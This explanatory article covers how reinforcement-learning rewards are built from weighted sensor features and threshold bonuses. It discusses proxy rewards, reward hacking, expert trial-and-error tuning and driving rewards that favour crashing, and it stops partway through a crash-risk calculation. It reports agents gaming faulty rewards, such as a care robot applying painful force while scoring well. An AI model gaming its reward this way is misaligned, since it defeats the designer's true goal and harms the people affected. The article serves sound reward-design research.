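# Weighted-Sum and Threshold Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: How They Misdirect Agents

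## How a reward is built from sensor readings, weights and thresholds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, such as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. A robot or a self-driving car has no such rules, so an engineer writes a formula that turns sensor readings into a number. Typically the engineer multiplies each reading by a chosen weight, sums the results, and adds a fixed bonus or penalty when a reading crosses a threshold. The total is a substitute for a goal that is harder to measure, and an agent can sometimes raise the total without advancing the goal.

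### Agents, policies and returns

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything the agent cannot set directly, then moves to a new state and produces a reward. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the distances to nearby walls, and the action might be a wheel speed. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy but not the reward formula.

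What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, or episode. Later rewards often count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps after the first counts as 7.29. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts. Because the agent maximises a sum, small rewards can outweigh a large one if they recur often enough. Without discounting, 0.1 per step for 200 steps adds up to 20, twice as much as a single bonus of 10.

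The return also ranks policies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that changing the formula typically changes the ranking, and with it the best policy. Better learning finds the top-ranked policy more reliably, but it cannot correct a bad ranking.

### The general form

Most hand-written rewards fit one pattern:

r = Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ cⱼgⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what sets it |
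|---|---|---|
| r | the reward for one step | the formula |
| fᵢ | a feature: a number computed from sensor readings, such as speed or distance to the goal | the designer chooses the feature; the sensors supply its value |
| wᵢ | the weight on that feature | the designer |
| gⱼ | a threshold flag: 1 when a reading is past a fixed limit, otherwise 0 | the designer chooses the limit; the sensors supply the reading |
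| cⱼ | the bonus (if positive) or penalty (if negative) attached to the flag | the designer |

The agent sets nothing in this table. It affects r only through its actions, which change what the sensors read.

Software for training robots builds rewards this way. In the mjlab framework, according to its documentation page *Rewards*, every reward term is a function that returns a number at each step, and a "reward manager" computes the weighted sum. The sample configuration gives a weight of 1.0 to being alive and −0.0001 to a measure of joint torque. Isaac Lab, another robot-learning framework, includes similar yes-or-no terms. In its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*, one term equals 1 while the episode has not terminated, and another equals 1 when it terminates for any reason but a timeout.

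The typical reward in driving research is also a weighted linear combination of attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write and revise reward code, notes that most of the resulting functions are weighted sums too, and that later revisions mainly tune the coefficients. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), two language models play a stakeholder and a facilitator and settle through dialogue on a small set of features, which are then combined linearly.

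*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) justifies the weighted sum with an older argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that any nonlinearity can go into the features. For example, a feature can be the square of a speed. A threshold flag is the extreme case, a feature that jumps suddenly when a reading crosses a set value. Linear rewards are also easy to interpret. Shi and Knox observe that only the direction of the weight vector matters, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. The designer is therefore choosing exchange rates between the terms. In mjlab's sample configuration, one step of staying alive offsets 10,000 units of the torque measure.

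### Why designers do not simply reward the goal

Designers often can't measure the goal directly. Shi and Knox take what a passenger might want from a drive and look for a measurable stand-in for each wish. Trip duration in seconds is a good stand-in for saving time, and cost in dollars is a good one for saving money. For avoiding collisions, they suggest either peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These fit less well, because a car that rightly brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian still records a high peak acceleration. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being, which is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch-time instead.

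In other tasks, the goal is measurable but the measurement comes too rarely to learn from. Knox and colleagues note that much of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the car has or has not arrived. After minutes or hours of driving, it is hard to tell which of thousands of small actions deserve the credit. The problem is worse for an agent that starts out acting more or less at random, because it may never reach the goal. It then receives only zero rewards and has nothing to improve on.

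*RDA* (2026), which describes a system for automated reward design, uses both sparse and dense rewards as baselines. The sparse reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and it serves as the lower bound on performance. The benchmarks' developers wrote the dense rewards by hand, and these give the agent feedback at nearly every step. For ManiSkill, a collection of manipulation tasks, they typically combine distance terms with success bonuses. For HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, they include terms for object tracking and closeness to the goal, as well as penalties for poor balance.

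Reward shaping adds extra reward, beyond the reward for the outcome itself, to guide learning, but it can also discourage useful behaviour. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications on autonomous driving that they reviewed. One of those rewards penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Priority scores, and a patrol robot that picks the wrong room

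The same arithmetic appears in priority scores, which determine what a person or machine attends to first. In hospitals using the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff give each vital sign points according to how far it lies from normal and add the points up. They add 2 more, in effect a threshold flag, if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency one. A score of 3 on any single measure also triggers an urgent review on the ward, whatever the total, because one alarming reading could otherwise be missed when several normal ones keep the total low.

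Rescue robots use similar scores. In *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026), a four-legged robot scores frontiers, the edges of the area it has mapped so far, and heads for the one with the highest score. Each possible sign of a victim raises a frontier's score, and raises it more if the sign is close or the robot's confidence in it is high. Difficult terrain and long travel lower the score. *PA-SaR* (2026) scores a robot's candidate paths by how many new cells the robot would see, how high its map confidence would be and how vulnerable a person at that position might be. The designers scale each score before weighting it, so that the weights express relative importance. Without this scaling, each weight also depends on its sensor's units, so comparing two weights directly can mislead.

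A small invented example shows how such a score goes wrong. A patrol robot in a large building decides which room to inspect first by computing, for every room:

score = 0.01 × temperature in °C + 0.3 × smoke density (0 to 1) + 1 if the temperature is above 60 °C

| Term | Room A: 61 °C, no smoke | Room B: 58 °C, full of smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × temperature | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 × smoke density | 0.00 | 0.30 |
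| flag for more than 60 °C | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Score** | **1.61** | **0.88** |

The robot goes to room A, which may be a boiler room on an ordinary day, while room B is very probably on fire.

Heat and smoke are both signs of danger, and an alarm limit of 60 °C is defensible. The problem is how much the terms count relative to one another. The three-degree difference between the rooms changes the score by 0.03 through the temperature weight and by 1 through the flag. Without the flag, room B would score higher, at 0.88 to 0.61. With it, room B would come first only if the smoke weight exceeded 1.03. The weights are also hard to compare because they apply to different units. The smoke weight of 0.3 looks thirty times as large as the temperature weight of 0.01, yet a rise from 20 °C to 50 °C adds as much to the score as going from clear air to dense smoke.

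A machine uses a priority score differently from a reward. The patrol robot follows a fixed rule, "go where the score is highest", and learns nothing. If a designer instead used the score as a reward for each inspection, training would gradually shift the policy towards hot, clear rooms. The score would still rank these two rooms in the same wrong order.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

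The proxy reward is the reward that the agent trains on. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and it is often unavailable during training. If it were easy to compute at every step, there would be little need for a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The two rewards need not have the same values, so the patrol score could use any scale as long as it ranked the burning room first.

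Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. An agent that does exactly what a bad formula rewards is hacking it, even though this takes no cunning.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the underlying idea precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

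J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on it than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is safe in this small setting, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

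Wrong weights also make a proxy hackable in some cases but not in others. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is still unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, truly worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone. A designer couldn't tell the two cases apart by looking only at the proxy.

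Hackability is a strict test because it counts any harmful change of policy, whether or not training would find it and however little harm it would do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to everyday use, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This sets a definite threshold for "doing badly", but the result depends on the base policy. The same learned driver might count as hacking when compared with a careful motorist but not with a reckless one.

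Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues trace it to Charles Goodhart's work of 1975. For example, watch-time may be a good indicator of whether people like a video until a system starts selecting videos to increase it. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that YouTube's emphasis on watch-time harmed user satisfaction.

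### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate each with road traffic.

- Misweighting: the terms are right and their relative importance is wrong. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, the latter to limit carbon emissions. If the weight on acceleration is too small, the reward penalises emissions too little.
- Ontological error: the proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed. These sound interchangeable, but holding a few cars on a slip road can raise the average speed of the many on the highway while the people in the held cars wait.
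- Scope error: the quantity is right but the designer measures it over too small a domain. Monitoring speed on every road is expensive, so the city monitors only highways, and congestion moves to local streets.

In the general formula, misweighting is an error in the numbers w and c, an ontological error is a wrong choice of feature, and a scope error is a wrong choice of where or when the sensors take readings. The patrol robot's reward could have all three errors if it gave smoke too little weight, used temperature as a proxy for fire, and relied on a single sensor by the door of a long room.

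Some faulty rewards don't fit clearly into one category. Pan and colleagues, who built nine faulty rewards of these kinds for their experiments, count one that omits the term for the political cost of pandemic restrictions as an ontological error, which stretches the definition. A misplaced threshold is also hard to classify. One could say that the 60 °C flag carries too large a bonus, or that "above 60 °C" was never the same thing as "dangerous".

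### A wrong reward or a failure to learn?

An agent may behave badly because its reward is wrong or because it has learned badly. Designers mostly tune rewards by trial and error, so they need to know which is the cause before they change the weights.

In his Stanford lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Andrew Ng gives a simple test for finding out why a learned controller performs badly. A team trains a controller for a model helicopter in simulation, using as its cost the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and intended positions. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The learned controller flies much worse than a human pilot. If it flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the team computes the same cost for the human pilot's flight. If the human's cost is lower, the learning algorithm has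 failed to minimise the cost. If the human's cost is equal or higher, even though the human plainly flies better, the cost function is wrong.

The test also applies to the patrol robot, with the sign reversed. An experienced guard goes to room B and scores 0.88. If a trained robot goes to room A, it scores 1.61, which is higher than the guard's score even though it does a worse job, so the fault is in the formula. If the robot instead wanders into a smoke-free corridor at 20 °C, it scores 0.20, which is lower than the guard's score, so the learning has failed. The formula is still faulty in this second case, because the robot will go to room A once its training improves.

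Designers can also check a reward formula before training an agent. Knox and colleagues recommend taking two sequences of events, one of which people agree is clearly better, and computing whether the formula gives that one the higher reward.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines HumanoidBench's own rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the study's two human raters judged all nine unnatural. The learning algorithm alone does not explain this, because two policies that the researchers wrote by hand earned comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place.

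## How designers choose the numbers

Designers mostly find weights and thresholds by trial and error. Knox, in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, describes four steps: write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm to test it with, train a policy, and, if the policy behaves wrongly, change the reward and train again. Of 24 reinforcement-learning experts who answered a survey, 92% had designed their latest reward this way, as had all eight driving-research teams who described their process. *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes each of its costs as a "fixed, hand-tuned linear combination of penalty terms".

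This is a search, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes down what it searches for:

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

Here A is the learning procedure, which takes a reward and returns a trained policy, and F is the designer's own score for that policy, such as the share of attempts in which a robot arm picks up a cube. The best reward R depends on A as well as on the goal, so a reward can score highest because it suits one learning algorithm rather than because it describes the task well.

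Researchers jokingly call the method "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Language models now run the same loop. In one round of Eureka, a system that uses a language model to write reward code, the model wrote eight rewards for teaching a simulated arm to press a button. The resulting policies' success rates ranged from zero to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model statistics on how each term had changed during training, and the model then revised the reward.

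### A complete reward: the guide dog Milo

Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026), in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*, publish every number in their reward. Milo, a four-legged robot with a handle, leads a blind person along pavements and corridors. Its policy sets the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and learns in a simulator that shows the scene from above.

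| Term | Weight | How the term works |
|---|---|---|
| Wall collision | −4.0 | flag: dog or handler touches a wall |
| Pedestrian collision | −3.0 | flag: dog or handler touches a pedestrian |
| Obstacle collision | −2.0 | flag: dog or handler touches an obstacle |
| Off the path | −0.1 | flag: dog or handler leaves the visible path |
| Forward speed | 2.0 | exp(−(v − 0.9)² / 0.3²), which peaks at 1 when v is 0.9 m/s |
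| Sideways speed | −0.1 | (speed / 1.5 m/s)² |
| Turning rate | −0.1 | (rate / 0.5 rad/s)² |
| Jerkiness | −0.1 | squared difference between this action and the last |
| Inner safety circle | −2.0 | share of a circle of radius 0.6 m that walls, obstacles or people fill |
| Outer safety circle | 1.0 | share of a circle of radius 1.2 m that is free of them |

Only a few of these numbers come from outside the training loop. The robot's hardware determines the top sideways speed and turning rate, and the target of 0.9 m/s is a comfortable walking pace. Golemo and colleagues chose the rest empirically. They picked the weights by success in simulation, which they define as keeping up forward speed with few collisions. They report that circles with smaller radii than the ones they chose gave more aggressive and dangerous policies, while larger ones gave "skittish" policies. Training takes about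 ten minutes, so they could make many attempts.

The weights set trade-offs that perhaps nobody intended. By a rough calculation, a step at 0.9 m/s in open space earns 2.0 for speed and 1.0 for the free outer circle. Slowing to 0.6 m/s cuts the speed term to 0.74, a loss of 1.26 per step. Touching an obstacle for one step reduces the reward by 2.0, plus something for the space the obstacle takes up in the circles. If that extra loss is small, two slow steps lose more reward than one brief bump. The table also gives a larger penalty for hitting a wall than for hitting a pedestrian, and the same penalty whether the robot or the blind person hits the obstacle.

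In tests on a real obstacle course, the learned policy protected the handler better than a conventional route planner did. The planner led the handler into a rubbish bin in all three runs, while the policy never put the handler in danger. Under the policy, however, the robot itself came within 25 cm of a planter in all three runs and touched it in two. Golemo and colleagues acknowledge that the policy does not always balance the handler's safety, its own safety and considerate behaviour around pedestrians. They attribute the robot's close passes to the priority they give the handler. The published collision weights do not give the handler priority, so it must come from some other part of the system, or the explanation is incomplete. The designers added a separate filter that slows or stops the robot near obstacles, whatever the policy commands.

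### How exact the numbers have to be

Trial and error would be harmless if almost any reasonable weights worked, which is nearly true for some tasks. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, varied the weight on distance to the target over three orders of magnitude and found hardly any difference, as long as the reward had no term for muscular effort. When the reward included an effort term, the balance between the two weights mattered, and too large an effort weight made the simulated person fail the task.

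Collision penalties behave similarly. *Trajectory First* (2025) calls tuning them tedious, because too small a penalty leads to unsafe policies and too large a penalty makes the robot avoid all contact. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty in a button-pressing task, a standard method for learning varied policies produced robots that never touched the button.

The form of a term can also affect how carefully the designer must set its weight. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to pick up objects with a hook and penalised abrupt changes in its commands. They tried weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. When the penalty applied to every change, the drone learned to hook the object only at 0.02, and even then training became unstable later. When the penalty applied only to changes beyond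 a threshold, the drone learned the task at all three weights.

Weights also interact, which makes it hard to adjust them one at a time. Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, started with a reward that gave a small drone moderate behaviour and worked out rules for making it faster or slower. For fast flight, they made the reward for horizontal position more sensitive to distance, cut the weight on low speed from 0.10 to 0.08 and raised the speed at which an episode ends. For slow, careful flight, they changed nearly every term. They even cut the penalty on abrupt commands from 0.1 to 0.02, although that penalty encourages smoothness, because they had already tightened the limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and combining a tight limit with a strong penalty leaves the drone hovering well off its target.

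In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), a human expert and a language model separately adjusted a racing agent's reward weights over several rounds, using the same performance figures. The model's adjustments reduced the rate at which the car left the road from 83.2% to 14.8% and raised its average speed. The expert's results varied more between rounds, and according to the paper, large manual adjustments sometimes made performance worse.

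### Four numbers in a small grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how trial and error affects a reward. Its test task, Hungry Thirsty, is set on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible.

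The reward depends on two flags, hungry and thirsty, and the designer picks one number for each of the four combinations. In the list [a, b, c, d], a is the reward for being hungry and thirsty, b for hungry only, c for thirsty only and d for neither. The true goal, [0, 0, 1, 1], gives 1 for each step without hunger, and the agent must discover that it has to drink in order to eat. Many designers prefer to add a reward for drinking or a penalty for hunger, which often speeds up learning.

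Booth and colleagues let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that plainly favoured endless drinking, which left 5,196. They trained agents on each reward under different settings and scored it by the number of steps without hunger over all of training. If some rewards are simply good, the same ones should score well under every setting.

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two settings put about 53.5% of pairs of rewards in the same order.

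| What changed | Rewards compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor: 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor: 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor: 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate: 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm: PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm: PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm: A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| Algorithm: PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
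| Algorithm: DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| Algorithm: A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

The learning rate sets how much the agent revises its estimates after each experience. PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning are standard learning algorithms. The researchers found that a reward's performance under one setting was almost no help in predicting its performance under another.

In one extreme case, an agent given the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] spent 232,055 of a possible million steps without hunger when trained with DDQN, but 107 when trained with A2C. In another, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99, and the gap remained when the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times.

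Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorises its training examples. A reward is overfitted if it performs better than some alternative under the settings the designer tried but worse over the wider range of settings the designer might have used. If a team tunes its reward with one algorithm and then compares several algorithms on that reward, the comparison favours the algorithm used for tuning.

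Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. Steps without hunger during training measure how fast an agent learns as well as what it learns, so a reward with a low score may still eventually lead to good behaviour. Also, the comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by human experts and all encoding the task when food and water were close together. Excluding the plainly bad rewards left less for the algorithms' rankings to agree on, and the sample is so small that most of the correlations are too uncertain to distinguish from a weak positive one. Neither the exclusion of bad rewards nor the small sample affects the results for the 5,196 rewards.

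### What thirty experts did

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to solve Hungry Thirsty in an hour. Each person chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. The first 12 people struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

To check a submitted reward, the researchers calculated its best policy directly, so that the learning algorithm could not affect the result, and compared that policy with the best policy for the true goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners. The experts had to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, so the other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. A designer who tested only an easy layout would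 miss many of these faults.

Participant P25 submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] and explained the choice by ranking the states: being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, not being thirsty is better than not being hungry, and being both hungry and thirsty is worst. This is a reasonable ranking of individual moments, but an agent rewarded with these numbers does best by drinking forever.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the water and food are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid, and that a drink always removes thirst before the agent collects its reward. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step, or 2.7 over nine steps. An agent that walks to the food earns 0.3 on each step until thirst arrives and −1 on each step after that. The chance that it is still not thirsty after k steps is 0.9ᵏ, so its expected reward on step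 k is

0.3 × 0.9ᵏ − 1 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

Over nine steps, this adds up to about −1.8. The agent also has only a 39% chance of reaching the food while able to eat.

Even a lucky trip to the food earns less than drinking for the same number of steps. If the agent reaches the food before getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way. It then eats ten times on average before getting thirsty, earning 1 for each of the first nine meals and −0.35 for the last. It loses 9 on the walk back and earns 0.3 for the next drink. The trip takes 29 steps and earns 2.65 in total, while drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. When the food is three steps away, a similar estimate that also counts unlucky trips, on which the agent turns back, gives almost equal rewards for eating and drinking.

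P25's mistake was common. In their spoken comments, 83% of the experts judged how good each state was in itself, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Some experts did both. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 chose the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

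The experts overfitted too. Of the 22 who tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that gave at least 20,000 more steps without hunger, out of a million, with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 steps without hunger with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031. This definition of overfitting is lenient, because a small lead with any one algorithm was enough, and the researchers did not count how well the submitted reward did with the expert's own choice of algorithm.

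All but one of the experts added guidance to the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true goal alone. They may have done so more out of habit than need.

Hungry Thirsty is one small task with a known true goal, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, 17 of them doctoral students. An experienced engineer with weeks to work might do better. But real rewards have more than four numbers, and most real tasks have no true score to check them against.

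A later study used a harder task and more experienced people. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. The participants watched pairs of landings, learned which of each pair an expert preferred, and adjusted the weights until the total rewards matched those preferences as closely as they could. Five saw only each landing's total reward. The other six also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall.

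The group without the score changed its weights about 50 times on average, but agents trained on the results landed on the pad in only 20% of attempts. The group with the score made about 44 changes and reached 63%. Both figures are very uncertain because the groups were so small. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed in 100% of attempts, so good weights did exist. Muslimani and colleagues did not let participants train an agent between changes, so the study tested choosing weights by calculation, not the full loop of adjusting weights and retraining.

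### When trial and error is the right method

Trial and error catches obvious faults. If a robot never touches the button, its designer can tell after one training run that the collision penalty is too high. About half of the experts who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty named a specific error before they changed their reward. One, P5, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty also punished the agent on its way back to the water.

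Tuning the numbers is also legitimate when it corrects the designer's idea of the task. Nobody knows in advance how much room a guide dog and its handler need, and Milo's designers learned it partly by watching robots that passed too close or shied away from everything. Changing the radius made the reward a better description of what they wanted. Changing a weight because PPO then learns faster does not correct the designer's idea of the task, even though both edits look the same in the code.

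The method can correct only problems the designer notices. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and force is hard to see on video. On that benchmark's tasks, people's ratings of whether the robot had completed its task correlated weakly with the official scores (0.36), compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing buttons.

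Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second freely, like a learning rate, and still judge every policy by the first. Knox suggests plotting the returns from both during training. If the return from the second reward rises while the return from the first stalls or falls, the agent is learning to collect the added guidance. Both suggestions depend on the designer writing the first reward correctly, which 16 of the 30 experts failed to do on a small grid. Inverse reward design allows for such mistakes by treating the written reward as evidence about the goal rather than its definition.

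## What fixed weights make an agent prefer

Because the return ranks policies, a designer can work out without any training whether a formula puts a crash above a safe stop. Without discounting, the return over an episode is

G = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

where F₁ is the total of the first feature over the episode, F₂ the total of the second, and so on. The weights act as fixed exchange rates, with one unit of F₁ always worth w₁/w₂ units of F₂. So if a designer gives a collision a finite penalty and pays for every metre driven, some number of metres pays for a collision.

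### Eight checks on nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues looked for such exchange rates in the 19 driving papers they reviewed. They studied ten of these closely. This mostly meant writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. They also proposed eight checks a designer can run on a reward.

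| Check | What to look for | What the driving papers showed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | two trips that people rank one way and the formula ranks the other way | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | too lenient in all 9 |
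| Learnable loopholes | bad behaviour that raises the return | no catastrophic case; one racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | outcomes that matter but have no term | not counted |
| Redundant attributes | two terms that measure the same outcome | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | numbers tuned to make one agent perform better | all 8 teams who described their process |
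| Incomplete description | a reward, discount factor, time step or ending condition left out | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. Redundancy matters because it unintentionally changes an exchange rate. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts the damage to the car twice.

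The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking, keeping to the centre of the lane and steering straight ahead. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Knox and colleagues distinguish these terms from true costs such as fuel. A correctly weighted fuel cost can make a car accelerate less, but the fuel saved is worth the slower acceleration. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value in itself, so anything the car gives up to earn that bonus is wasted.

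### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues estimated both returns for nine of the ten rewards, leaving out one task in which collisions seem to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. One of those seven was for a racing video game, where, they note, road-safety standards do not apply.

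The table gives their estimates for six of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, first reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, second reward | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

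(For the last crash, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The indifference point it goes on to calculate matches −2,342.)

The first city-driving reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the penalty for a wreck. The second adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. Driving at 60 km/h offsets that penalty in less than 0.2 seconds.

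These estimates leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Where parking earns 0 and driving earns reward from the start, discounting would make a distant crash count for even less.

Despite these rankings, a trained car still has reason to avoid collisions. A crash ends the episode in these tasks, so a moving car also loses the reward for the rest of the route, about 500 in the first city-driving example. This loss discourages crashing far more than the penalty does, but a car that cannot make progress has no such reward to lose. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car blocked by an obstacle. If the reward penalises lack of progress, a long wait can reduce the car's total reward more than hitting the obstacle would.

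The roundabout reward could make a car prefer crashing to waiting. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, and an episode lasts at most 50 seconds. A car that meets an obstacle at the start and cannot get round it loses 50 by waiting and about 10 by driving into it. With the discount factor that the reward's designers used, the car still loses about 29 by waiting.

### How many kilometres per crash?

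Passing the second check takes only a modest penalty, because the alternative is a certain crash. Real driving carries a small risk on every trip, so the third check asks how large a risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that end safely, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked:

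G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

For each crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. So at the indifference point,

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

A moving car gets a higher reward than a parked one only if it crashes less often than this.

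In an invented reward, a 1 km trip earns 10, spread evenly along the way, parking earns 0, and a crash incurs a penalty C. Crashing halfway then returns 5 − C. Putting these values into the formula gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10. The distance per crash comes to C/10 kilometres, which is how far the agent must drive, at 10 per kilometre, to offset one crash penalty.

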